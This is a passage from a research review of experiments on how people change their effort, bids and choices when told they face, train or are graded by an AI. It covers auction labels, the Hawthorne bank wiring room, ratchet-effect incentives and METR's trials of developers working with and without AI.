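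This is direct evidence, because people's knowledge that a co-worker was a machine changed while the co-worker's average output did not. But nobody worked alone, so the shortfall could mean either that the program discouraged people or that human colleagues pushed them above their usual level. Corgnet and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that people work harder to raise a colleague's pay, to avoid earning less than a colleague, or because a colleague will see their work, and that software prompts none of these motives. If they are right, a baseline collected in a room of human contestants could be too high for comparison with someone who works alone.

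Research on games also suggests that people are more motivated against human opponents than against computers. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people who believed they were playing against a human or a computer, and pooled the results of nine. Human opponents had an advantage of 0.63 standard deviations across measures of motivation, emotion and arousal, and 0.44 for motivation alone. In 11 of the 20 studies, the experimenters disguised whether the opponent was human, so at least some of the difference probably comes from what players believed about the opponent rather than how it played. The review did not cover performance, and only three of the studies called the opponent an "AI", while most of the others used "computer" or a more specific description.

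One of the three was Yokoi and Nakayachi's *Human Motivation in Competition Against Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which had more than 1,100 participants across two experiments. Every participant played and lost a one-to-one game of skill and luck against either an AI or what they believed was another participant. Those who lost to the AI were less willing to play again, even though they rated their chances of winning no lower. Their reluctance seems to come more from indifference to beating a machine than from discouragement at losing. The finding may not be robust, because the differences Ito calculated for three earlier experiments by the same psychologists were small or close to zero.

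Being unwilling to play a rematch is different from putting less effort into work. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured actual exertion and included the group that the Cornell experiments lacked. The researchers recruited 280 students in Lausanne and randomly assigned them to exercise alone, with a human partner, or with an AI partner called Alex, shown as either a human figure or a cyborg. Everyone had a goal of 10,000 steps a day. Alex sent encouraging messages and reported invented step counts, which a language model adjusted to give each student a manageable challenge.

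Over the three months with partners, weekly steps fell in the group without one, and they fell further in both AI groups, by about 0.10 on what appears to be a scale of standard deviations. This is weak evidence that the AI partners reduced effort. In direct comparisons of step counts, neither AI group differed clearly from the students who exercised alone, and the only clear gap was between students with human partners and those with the cyborg. The extra fall also persisted for three months after Alex was gone, and it doubled among students who had had the human-looking version, which would be strange if competing with Alex was the cause. Only 128 students provided data for the full six months, so dropout may also have made the groups differ.

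In the interviews, some students said Alex's count was a useful benchmark, but others could not take the contest seriously. "There isn't a person walking in front of me," one said, and called the numbers arbitrary. That objection does not apply to a robot arm that moves real blocks, or to a model that answers the same exam questions as the people it is compared with. How people respond to a machine rival may therefore depend on whether they believe it is doing the same task, which depends partly on how the researchers describe it. The auction experiment in *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) varied such descriptions, but it measured people's bids rather than their effort.

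## Bidders told they may face a machine: separating the label from the opponent

In the Cornell experiments, the robot's projected score and its actual speed always changed together, so participants may have reacted to the score on the screen, the moving arm or both. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, varied the description of an opponent separately from the opponent itself. In their online auction, some people read that they would face a human and others that they would or might face an AI, and most of the descriptions were paired with more than one kind of opponent. The experiment is direct evidence of an information effect, but it measured how high people bid, not how well they worked.

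### An auction in which the loser also pays

Two players compete for a prize of 100 points. Each click raises a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far. When the round ends, both players pay their last bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Only the player who is behind can end the round, either by conceding or by doing nothing for ten seconds.

Suppose Anna has bid 60 and Ben 55. If Ben concedes, he loses 55 points and Anna earns 40. If he bids 65 and Anna concedes, he earns 35 and she loses 60. Anna can reason the same way, so the bids climb. Once Anna has bid 100 and Ben 95, Ben would lose 95 points by conceding but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. He therefore has a reason to bid more than the prize is worth, and Anna then faces the same choice.

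Ferraz and Houf recruited 1,395 people in Britain, who formed 362 pairs of two humans and 671 pairs of a human and an AI. Each pair played 30 rounds. The stakes were small, since the prize was worth 20 pence and anyone who finished below zero got no bonus. A player far below zero had little to lose by bidding on, which may have pushed up prices in every condition.

The two AI opponents learned from about 104,000 actions by the 206 human pairs who played first. One copied typical human play. The other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well, and participants who read about it were told it was "an AI trained to play optimally". The phrase accurately described its training, but the AI's median total over 30 rounds was a loss of 85 points.

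### How the design separates two effects

Each participant read one of nine descriptions of their opponent. Some named a single kind of opponent, such as "a human" or "an AI". Others said the opponent was equally likely to be either of two kinds, and one mentioned only "an opponent". Ferraz and Houf did not deceive anyone, so some combinations of description and opponent never occurred. For example, nobody who read "a human" faced an AI.

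Their regression for a pair's average price is, written out in full,

price = α + β₁(faced imitating AI) + β₂(faced optimising AI) + γ₁(told human) + γ₂(told imitating AI) + γ₃(told optimising AI) + γ₄(told "an AI") + ε.

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement applies to the pair and 0 otherwise. A "told" bracket equals 1 if the description named that opponent, either for certain or as one of two possibilities. The constant α is the price for pairs of humans who had read only "an opponent". The β terms are opponent effects, the γ terms are information effects, and ε is what the other terms don't explain.

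The regression can estimate these effects despite the missing combinations, because the data contain at least one direct comparison for each. Among pairs of humans, 206 had read "a human" and 49 had read "an opponent", and the difference between the two groups gives γ₁. People who had read only "an opponent" faced all three kinds of opponent, and comparing those kinds gives β₁ and β₂. The other cells add more comparisons of both labels and opponents.

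To cover the gaps, the model assumes that a label has the same effect whoever the opponent is, and that an even chance of facing a human has the same effect as certainty. If the word "human" matters more when the opponent also plays like one, the model will not capture the difference, and nobody can check for it among people told for certain that they faced a human.

### Prices under each label

The median pair's auctions closed at an average of 50 points, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize. Ferraz and Houf therefore estimated effects on the median, which a few auctions with very high bids cannot distort. The constant α was 56.2 points. The prize was 100 points, so each effect in the table is also a percentage of the prize.

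| Difference from pairs of humans told only "an opponent" | Effect on median price | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Told that a human was or might be the opponent | +6.7 | 0.021 |
| Told that an optimising AI was or might be | −8.8 | 0.013 |
| Told that an imitating AI was or might be | +0.3 | 0.93 |
| Told that "an AI" was or might be | −3.2 | 0.28 |
| Faced the imitating AI | −9.3 | 0.016 |
| Faced the optimising AI | −9.3 | 0.004 |

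When participants read the full description of their opponent as "human or AI-Optimal", the effects of the two labels nearly cancel out. The predicted price is 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 = 54.1 against a human and 9.3 lower, or 44.8, against the optimising AI.

The human and optimising labels differ by 15.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.9 to 25.1. Ferraz and Houf conclude that the content of a description matters, rather than just the distinction between human and machine. That seems plausible, but the evidence on the generic label is weak. The p-value for its effect implies an interval from about −9 to +3, so "an AI" could have had almost the same effect as the optimising label. The result does not show that researchers can safely mention "an AI" as long as they leave out how good it is.

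The estimates of the information effects are also limited because people were not assigned to descriptions fully at random. Each combination of a description and its possible opponents ran as a separate session, so differences between the people who joined on different days could contribute to the estimates. Everyone who read about the optimising AI took part in the last block of sessions, in March, while the pairs told for certain that they faced a human all played in the first session, in February. The sessions had identical listings and pay, and people could not see their condition before joining, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The estimates of the opponent effects are slightly more reliable because, in sessions with two equally likely opponents, each person's opponent was chosen at random.

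The opponent effects, however, are specific to these two programs and changed over time. In the first round, pairs with an AI closed at a median of about 75 points, compared with 47 for human pairs. From the third or fourth round on, pairs with an AI closed lower than human pairs. A single-round experiment would have suggested that facing an AI raises prices. Only 5.1% of pairs with an AI reached a truce in which both players finished ahead, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. The programs had few such truces to learn from, since only 28 of the 206 pairs that supplied the training data had reached one.

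### Raising a bid while already ahead

A player in this auction can raise when behind or when already ahead. Ben's move from 55 to 65 is a response, because Anna was ahead. If Anna raises her own bid from 60 to 65 while Ben is still at 55, she is re-raising. She doesn't have to do this, and it reduces her profit from 40 to 35 if Ben then concedes. Re-raises were still common, and for the typical participant they made up a little over half of what their own bids added to the price.

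The labels changed how often participants re-raised but had little effect on how often they responded. In the reference group, the typical participant responded 2.4 times a round and re-raised 1.2 times. The human label added 0.6 re-raises and no responses. The optimising label reduced re-raises by 0.7 and responses by 0.2, though its effect on responses could easily be zero. So the labels seem to have affected how aggressively people bid when they had a choice, not whether they kept bidding once they were behind. Ferraz and Houf did not plan this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation.

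Facing an AI increased re-raising far more, by 9.7 to 11.3 bids a round, but the programs' behavior explains this more simply. Neither program ever conceded when it was only one step behind, so a human could win a round only by re-raising to put it at least two steps behind. The programs also took longer to bid, which gave people more time to click again. A different program with the same description could remove both causes.

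Participants' beliefs are less clear. After the last round, 78% guessed that they had faced an AI, including 61.4% of those who had read that their opponent was certainly human. Ferraz and Houf infer that the human label could raise prices even among people who did not believe it. But they asked only at the end, so some of the doubters may have believed the label for much of the game.

### The same bids under a computer label

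In *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal*, Teubner, Adam and Riordan (2015) removed the effect of how opponents bid in a different way. In their Karlsruhe laboratory, 72 students bid against one another, and a week later 48 others bid against computer agents that replayed the first group's bids. Any difference in results should therefore come from knowing that the opponents were computers, or from some difference between the two groups of students.

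Three bidders each submitted one sealed bid in every auction. A bidder who valued the item at 90 and won with a bid of 65 would earn 25, and the losers paid nothing. The computer label made people calmer. Before bidding in auctions they had a reasonable chance of winning, their heart rates were 1.79% above resting level, compared with 3.92% for people facing humans. Their skin also reacted less when they learned whether they had won. In a bargaining experiment, Adam, Teubner and Gimpel likewise found less emotional behaviour towards computers.

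Yet the bids hardly changed. People facing computers bid 0.5 units less on average, with a 95% interval from about −2.3 to +1.3. Teubner and colleagues also report a significant fall of 3.1 units, but only in a model that includes heart rate. Because the label itself changed people's heart rates, that model does not measure the label's total effect, which is what matters for a human baseline. Teubner and colleagues acknowledge that average bidding was "nearly identical" when the analysis leaves out arousal.

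This result conflicts less with the 2026 auction than it first appears to. Ferraz and Houf found the effect in bidders raising again while already ahead, which a sealed-bid auction doesn't allow. The computer label was also closer to their generic "an AI" than to a machine trained to play optimally. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these two differences matters more.

### Expecting algorithms in a market

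In an experimental asset market, knowing that a machine might be present appeared to make people trade more sensibly. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, put 216 men, most of them students, into markets of six traders. Each share paid a random dividend averaging 24 units in each of 15 rounds, so it was worth 15 × 24 = 360 units at the start and 24 fewer after every round. Traders had a printed table of these values, but prices in such markets usually climb well above them and then crash.

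Farjam and Kirchkamp randomly assigned participants to three conditions. People in the first knew that all the traders were human. People in the second and third knew only that they were in one of those two conditions, and that an algorithm was trading in the third. The first two conditions both had only human traders, so comparing them isolates the effect of thinking an algorithm might be trading, and nobody had to be told anything false.

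The researchers also controlled what people imagined an algorithm would do. They asked participants in a pilot experiment how an algorithm would trade, then showed everyone in the main experiment a word cloud of the answers. An earlier study by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt had described the algorithms only to people who might face them, so the extra information could have caused its results.

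Prices stayed closer to the true value when an algorithm might be present. The published version, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, also reports "clearly smaller" bubbles. In the working paper, the statistical model gives odds of 20,000 to 1 that overpricing was larger when people could rule out algorithms, but this is based on only 12 markets in each condition. Only 13 of the 72 people in the condition where an algorithm might be present thought afterwards that one had been active, so here too the effect may not have needed a firm belief.

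Later experiments have not reproduced the finding that price bubbles shrink when traders are told they may face an algorithm. *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets* (Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, 2023) compared eight sessions in which human traders had read that an algorithm might take part with eight in which they had not. It found no significant effect of the announcement and cites a 2018 study by Leal and Hanaki with the same result. Its market had two linked assets, and prices tended to fall below the true value rather than rise above it, so there was no ordinary bubble for the announcement to shrink. Even so, the smaller bubbles are best treated as a finding from one type of market.

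### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), a University of Osaka study, changed the label and the opponent together, so it can't separate their effects. In the study, 78 people bargained for ten rounds over how to split 100 points. A third of them faced other people and the rest faced OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and everyone knew which kind of opponent they had. Players alternated offers until one was accepted, up to three offers. Each refusal reduced the value of any later deal, to 60% for the player who had made the first offer and 40% for the other.

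People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 openings to humans and 9 of 130 to the AI. The difference could be an information effect, since participants knew that the AI's points would go to nobody. It could also be an opponent effect, because the averages cover all ten rounds and people had time to learn how the AI bargained. An offer made in the first round would not reflect that learning.

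The label made no visible difference to which offers people accepted. They accepted 85.3% of opening offers below 50 points from humans and 86.0% of those from the AI. However, the AI opened with exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 cases, so its offers varied much less than those from human proposers.

In a third condition, participants knew that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so they could infer that another person might receive what their AI opponent earned. Acceptance of low offers rose to 97.6%, but people offered the AI no more than before (38.3 points). Fu and colleagues think people were reluctant to turn down an offer when this might cost another person money. If so, people's response to a machine depends partly on who receives its earnings. Workers may likewise react differently to an AI that a researcher is testing than to one their employer might buy.

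### From bids to work

The best bid depends on what the opponent will do. Someone who expects a machine to play well may sensibly bid less, and a trader who thinks the others will price a share correctly has less reason to overpay in the hope of selling it on. Both can lower their bids without becoming less skilled, so the 8.8-point fall in price is not a valid estimate of d, the shift in a human score. It is also unclear whether the fall counts as better or worse play. Lower prices leave more of the prize as profit, but the optimising label also made it 4.6 percentage points less likely that both players finished ahead.

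People who answer benchmark questions alone have no such strategic reason to change what they do, because the right answer is the same whatever the AI does, but the effect on motivation could still carry over. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a possible human opponent arouses a competitive motive, while a machine described as playing optimally makes competing seem futile. If they are right, a worker who reads that the AI is nearly unbeatable might skip optional effort, such as rechecking answers, but still do everything the task requires. Their data cannot separate this motive from a strategic response, and the auction involved no work that participants could do well or badly.

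When people interact directly with the AI, as in a game or a negotiation, their scores against one version may not hold for the next, even if the instructions stay the same, because the new version plays differently.

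## People who change their output because a standard or a machine will be built on it

Employees often have reason to think that their results will later be used against them, unlike the students who counted letters beside a robot or the bidders in the online auction. If a firm measures its staff to set a quota, or to train a system that may take over their work, they may adjust their output because it affects what happens to them afterwards. The best-known evidence is indirect and comes from a 1930s factory where the workers had no machine rival. More recent experiments provide direct evidence, because they varied whether people knew that an AI would learn from their choices or mark their work.

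### The bank wiring room

In June 1931, researchers at the Hawthorne Works put fourteen men who assembled telephone switching equipment in a separate room and watched them for almost a year. *Is there a Hawthorne effect?* (Geoffroy, 2019) describes the group as nine wiremen, three solderers and two inspectors. An observer sat in the room under orders never to intervene, while someone else interviewed the men about their lives. The men worked under the same conditions and pay system as the rest of their department.

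Management set a quota, which the men called the "bogey", and paid a piece rate for output above it. By one estimate that Geoffroy cites, the men could have produced 15 to 20% more without much more effort, and they would have earned more. They held back because they thought management would raise the bogey if output rose.

The group put pressure on men who departed from its output norm. Those who produced too much were called "bootlickers", those who produced too little were called "profiteers", and informing on the group to management could bring physical punishment. The norm was far from universal, since two of the nine wiremen were labelled bootlickers and three profiteers. Accounts differ on where the norm lay. Geoffroy places it at the bogey, but Talking About Organizations' *Management & the Worker*, a podcast's summary of the 1939 book on the experiments, places the men's idea of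 a fair "day's work" below what management demanded.

The 15 to 20% figure is an estimate of what the men could have done, and nobody saw them work at full pace long enough to check it. These were also Depression years, so the men may have been stretching out scarce work as well as protecting the quota. The researchers officially stopped observing in May 1932 because the men were working so slackly, but observation continued unofficially until February 1933. The company dismissed five of the fourteen men. Their replacements produced much less, but the researchers left those results out of their analysis.

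Conditions in the room matched those in the department, so the men had probably been restricting output long before anyone studied them. Saretsky could look for rivalry among teachers by comparing the contest year with earlier years, but the wiremen's earlier records would reflect the same restriction and so could not serve as an undisturbed baseline. If those records showed 100 units a day and the men could have made 115 to 120, a machine that made 110 would beat their typical performance but not their maximum.

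### Why holding back can pay

A two-day example shows the incentive. A worker can make 100 units a day comfortably and 120 at full pace. The quota on the first day is 100, and every unit above the quota earns a $1 bonus. The worker would give up 40 cents to avoid the effort of making each unit beyond 100. On the second day, the quota equals whatever the worker made on the first, and anyone who misses it loses the job.

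| Choice on day 1 | Net gain, day 1 | Net gain, day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 120 | $12 | −$8 | $4 |
| Make 100 | $0 | $12 | $12 |

A worker who works at full speed on the first day earns $20 in bonuses for effort valued at $8. On the second day, the worker has to make 120 just to keep the job, which takes another $8 of effort and earns no bonus. A worker who makes only 100 on the first day keeps the low quota, can safely make 120 on the second day for the $20 bonus, and ends up $8 better off.

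Let p be the bonus for an extra unit, c the cost of the effort, and k the amount by which the worker expects that unit to raise the next quota. The unit brings p − c today and loses kp tomorrow, so it is worth making only if

p − c > kp, or k < 1 − c/p.

In the example, the worker should hold back if k is above 0.6. People who answer benchmark questions for an hour and never hear from the researchers again have a k of zero. Output restriction is therefore a more plausible problem when an employer tests its own staff than when a laboratory recruits strangers, although strangers can do poor work for other reasons.

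The same arithmetic explains why the wiremen needed a group norm. Suppose the quota follows the average output of nine workers. If one worker produces an extra unit, everyone's quota rises by only a ninth of a unit. That worker gains 60 cents today and loses about 11 cents tomorrow, so he profits from working faster. But the other eight lose about 89 cents between them, which leaves the group 40 cents worse off, so each man had an even stronger reason to stop the others from working faster.

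Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the standard rises with output and does not come back down. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment on whether the effect survives competition. Workers' early output could reveal their ability, and firms could then use that information to offer them worse terms. Workers held back substantially when each worker and firm could deal only with each other. They almost stopped holding back when there was competition in the later stage, whether firms competed for workers or workers competed for firms.

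It makes sense that competition between firms has this effect, since a worker can leave a firm that tightens its terms. Competition between workers presumably works differently, by making it risky to look unproductive. That second case is closer to a contest with an AI. If each extra unit also improves the worker's chance of keeping the job, and that improvement is worth s, the condition becomes

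p − c + s > kp.

A large s favours rivalry and a large k favours restriction. If the machine will be introduced whatever the workers do, s is close to zero. However, the experiment did not include a machine. A machine that learns from the workers it competes with would complicate this analysis, because good work would also improve the machine.

### Teaching an AI by example

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested what people do when they know a machine will learn from them. Their participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

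*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from Washington University in St. Louis, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Participants played for between $1 and $6, responding to proposals from other people or from an AI. The researchers told only some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. People who thought they were training an AI held out for a fair share more often, even though they lost money by doing so.

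Treiman and colleagues found the change whether or not participants stood to benefit from the training, so self-interest alone doesn't explain it. People who would later bargain with the AI had a reason to teach it to be generous, since better offers later might make up for the money they lost by rejecting one now. But in an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool likewise found that people gave up money to train an AI they would never meet. They seem to have cared about how the AI would treat other people, or perhaps about setting a good example.

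The change also persisted in a later session, when participants were told that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, but some participants may instead have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or not have believed that the training was over. Whichever explanation is right, telling people that the AI is gone does not restore their usual behaviour. Researchers who want to compare the same people with and without this knowledge should therefore collect the uninformed answers first. If the habit carries over between kinds of task, which these experiments did not test, paid online workers who regularly label data for AI companies may be a poor source of uninformed answers.

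This is direct evidence of an information effect, which matters whenever the same human choices are used both to train a system and to judge it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people normally accept 60% of low offers but only 50% when they know an AI is learning from them. If the recorded choices come from people who knew, an AI that accepts 60% would look 10 points too lenient even though it matches people's ordinary behaviour. One trained to accept 50% would look human, but it would be copying behaviour that people show mainly when they are teaching an AI.

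Like the wiremen, these participants gave up money, but they did it to improve the machine as they saw it rather than to hide what they could do. Nobody's job was at stake in the game, so it doesn't show how people would train a system meant to replace them. The ultimatum game also has no correct answer. A person who counts defects or answers an exam question has less freedom to express a preference, and would have to give a wrong answer on purpose or leave something out to influence what the AI learned.

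### Writing for an AI judge

Researchers increasingly use language models to grade written answers, so some people who provide human baselines are graded by an AI that neither competes with them nor learns from them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, studied the selection of candidates for jobs and educational programmes. People presented themselves as more analytical when an AI would assess them, because they believed AI particularly values analytical qualities.

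Participants in Goergen and colleagues' study changed how they described themselves, which is different from working harder or becoming better at a task. On a multiple-choice test, this would make little difference. In an essay or a piece of advice, people might cut the warmth or anecdotes that a human reader would have liked, and a comparison with a chatbot would understate how well they normally write for people. This extrapolates from self-presentation to work, and the study was not designed to measure a human baseline.

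Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) did measure work in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*. They asked 2,280 Americans recruited online to spend a few minutes on an unpaid task for a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed watched a short video about food shortages and wrote a message to encourage donations to a food bank. They learned who would evaluate the message only after agreeing to take part, so dislike of AI could not have affected who volunteered.

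The volunteers were split into five equal groups. Two groups expected human evaluators and two expected an AI. In each pair, one group was offered performance pay and the other was not. The pay was a cent for each point scored on a 100-point scale, plus $10 for writing one of the 20 best messages. The fifth group had no pay and learned that its AI evaluator would use "human-like" criteria, such as how sympathetic and relatable a message was.

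The researchers measured effort mainly by how long people spent writing, which they recorded without telling the volunteers. Volunteers with human evaluators and no pay took an average of 294 seconds. Among those with performance pay, the AI evaluator reduced writing time by about 24 seconds, but the evidence for any difference was weak (p = 0.07). Without pay, the reduction was about 7 seconds and could easily be zero.

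The effect was clearer among people who cared less about the cause. Before the task, Abel and colleagues asked the volunteers how much priority the government should give to food shortages, and they later split them at the median answer. In the less committed half, the AI evaluator reduced writing time by 36 seconds without pay and by 40 seconds with it, or 11 to 14%. It had no detectable effect on the more committed half. The difference between the halves was statistically significant in both pay conditions. The registered analysis plan included this comparison, so the result is less likely to have come from searching the data for an effect. Abel first filed a plan on 18 July 2025, the day the trial was due to start, and added another version two weeks later (public registration, *The Effect of AI vs Human Monitoring on Intrinsic Motivation*, 2025).

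Without pay, the average fall in writing time was only 7 seconds, but it may combine a fall in one group with a rise in the other. The less committed half wrote for 36 seconds less for the AI. If the halves were about the same size, the committed volunteers wrote for roughly 20 seconds longer, though that rise was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A baseline drawn from enthusiasts might therefore barely change when researchers announce an AI judge, while one drawn from people who are there for the money might fall.

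A 14% fall in effort also converts to a much smaller fall in score. A separate group of 1,000 people rated the messages, and an extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with a gain of 0.08 standard deviations in quality. At that rate, 36 seconds corresponds to about half a point out of 100. But the less committed volunteers without pay lost 3.5 points, seven times as much. They may have thought less carefully as well as for less time, or the estimate may be too high by chance, since the quality results were noisier than the writing times and did not differ significantly between the two halves. Either way, a researcher can't infer the shift in a human score directly from a shift in time on task.

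Volunteers rated the AI as less able to identify good messages, less fair and, at least without pay, less transparent. The largest gap was in ability, at about 1.1 points on a 0 to 10 scale in the unpaid groups. When Abel and colleagues adjusted for perceived ability, the fall of about 41 seconds among the less committed shrank by only a quarter, so the reasonable choice to take less care when the marker will not notice seems to explain only part of it. They attribute at least some of the remainder to a loss of motivation under an AI evaluator. That is plausible, but a single rating is a crude measure of what people believed about the AI, and a better one might have explained more.

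Two simple remedies failed. Performance pay raised effort overall but did not close the gap between people evaluated by a human and people evaluated by an AI. Describing the AI's criteria as human-like convinced people that emotional language would count in their favour, but did not make them trust the evaluation more or write for longer. For a human baseline, it is safer to use human graders or at least, if the study's ethics rules allow it, not to mention the AI grader until people have finished.

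About a week later, 1,331 of the volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median and wrote a campaign slogan without pay. On average, those with an AI evaluator spent about as long on the slogan as the others. Among people without performance pay who had scored below the median, those with an AI evaluator wrote for about 13 seconds (20%) less, though the evidence for this difference is borderline. By then people were reacting to an actual verdict as well as the prospect of one. In the first task they had not yet seen any of the AI's judgement, so the fall in effort there came only from being told that an AI would evaluate them.

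### When an employer records its staff

An employer that records its employees' screens, or asks them to write down how they do their jobs, could create all of these incentives at once, because management might use the recordings to set a new standard, train a system and have an AI score the staff. If the quota example is a guide, employees will slow down when they expect to be held to the pace they show. The bargaining experiments suggest instead that people will demonstrate the job as they think it ought to be done, perhaps by following a checklist they usually skip. A recording could then show slower and more careful work than the firm normally gets, even if nobody was trying to obstruct the project.

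Employees may also withhold some tasks from measurement instead of reducing their effort, as some software developers did in trials that would have required them to work without AI. Output per recorded task could then look normal even though the most revealing tasks were missing.

An employer could measure these changes by telling randomly chosen teams the purpose of the recordings first and comparing their work with that of teams not yet told. The records would have to cover what people left out as well as how fast they worked, because an employee who hides a useful shortcut may look like someone who doesn't know it.

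Surveys in which employees say they resist AI are not a substitute for such records. In the fundraising study, 30.3% of the people who rated the messages said they would be less likely to donate to an organisation that used AI to choose its appeals, and 2.7% said more likely. The volunteers who had written the messages could donate part of their own bonus, and those with an AI evaluator gave 4.5 to 6% less, a difference that chance could explain. Abel and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible, since donations would fall by 6% if 30% of people each gave 20% less. The survey could therefore be accurate about how many people object but be a poor guide to how much their behaviour changes.

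## Software developers asked to work without AI, 2025–2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, ran two trials in which it paid open-source developers to do some of their own tasks with AI and others without it. Their times without AI are the human baseline. In the second trial, so many developers declined to take part or withheld tasks that METR stopped trusting the result. Both trials are indirect evidence of how knowing about a comparison affects workers, because METR varied access to AI while every developer knew what METR was comparing.

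### The first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 tasks on large, mature projects. They had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. On tasks "with AI", developers were free to use it but did not have to. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and the average task took two hours.

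The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After finishing, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how long each task looked in advance. Write T for the time a task took and F for the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and let AI equal 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The model is

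log T = α + β·AI + δ log F + ε,

and the effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means 19% more time. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly longer ones. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks.

Becker and colleagues could not blind the trial, and they acknowledge that developers may have behaved differently because they knew about it. The clearest sign is that several developers said the experiment sometimes led them to overuse AI, although METR had told them to use it as much or as little as they found helpful. Those who had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible were slowed down somewhat more than those who used it as they normally would. Becker and colleagues consider the difference unclear, and with so few developers it could easily be due to chance. Overuse lengthens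 the times for tasks done with AI but does not change the human baseline.

Developers who use AI on tasks meant to be done without it contaminate the baseline. Reviewers checked 54 screen recordings of such tasks and found three in which the developer had used AI, at least once apparently by accident. At that rate, contamination would barely have changed the result. METR also excluded a developer for widespread cheating, which kept the baseline cleaner but may have removed someone who relied on AI more than the others did.

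Few developers in this trial seem to have avoided working without AI. They failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. They dropped another 24 on purpose, most often because the task was too hard, and said the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI was not the reason. But afterwards, one developer said they were unlikely to take part again because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

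### Tasks that never reached the coin flip

Many developers felt the same way by the second trial, which began in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By then, many developers had adopted coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do much of a task on their own.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the data as suggesting "material acceleration", a stronger conclusion than either interval supports by itself.

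METR believes the true time savings were probably larger, partly because of what participants told it and partly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to do half their tasks without AI, even for pay. In a METR (2026) survey, 30 to 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, explaining that "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

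The table shows what this does to a trial, using invented times for one developer's five tasks.

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Submitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| B | 90 | 90 | Yes |
| C | 120 | 110 | Yes |
| D | 150 | 90 | No |
| E | 180 | 60 | No |
| Average of A to C | 90 | 90 | |
| Average of all five | 120 | 84 | |

AI saves this developer 30% across all five tasks, but a trial of only the submitted tasks would show no savings. The coin flip cannot correct this error because it comes after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. Recruiting more developers who choose in the same way would not correct it either.

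The human baseline also drops from 120 minutes a task to 90, although the developer works at the same speed on every task. Comparing this baseline with the time an AI agent takes working alone on all five kinds of task would hold the agent to a standard set on only the shorter ones.

The trial also lost tasks after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose many developers like the one in the table submit all five tasks but give up on task E whenever they can't use AI. The average is then 105 minutes without AI and 84 with it, so the saving appears to be 20% instead of 30%. An adjustment for forecast times, like the one in the first trial, would remove part of this error by comparing tasks that looked equally long. It would not help if developers also give up on the long tasks they know suit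 AI best.

METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have made all of this worse. METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI, but that lower pay probably contributed. For example, doing the 20-hour task without AI takes 18 extra hours, for which METR would have paid $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour would accept the first offer and refuse the second. Because the pay, the AI tools and most of the developers all changed between the trials, it is impossible to tell from the data how much each mattered.

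### How much benefit was missing

Withholding tasks hides a large benefit from AI only if developers can tell which tasks it will speed up. In the first trial, their forecast of AI's average effect was off by 43 percentage points, but they ranked their tasks fairly well by how much AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. The withheld tasks therefore probably suited AI better than the submitted ones, though perhaps by less than the developers thought.

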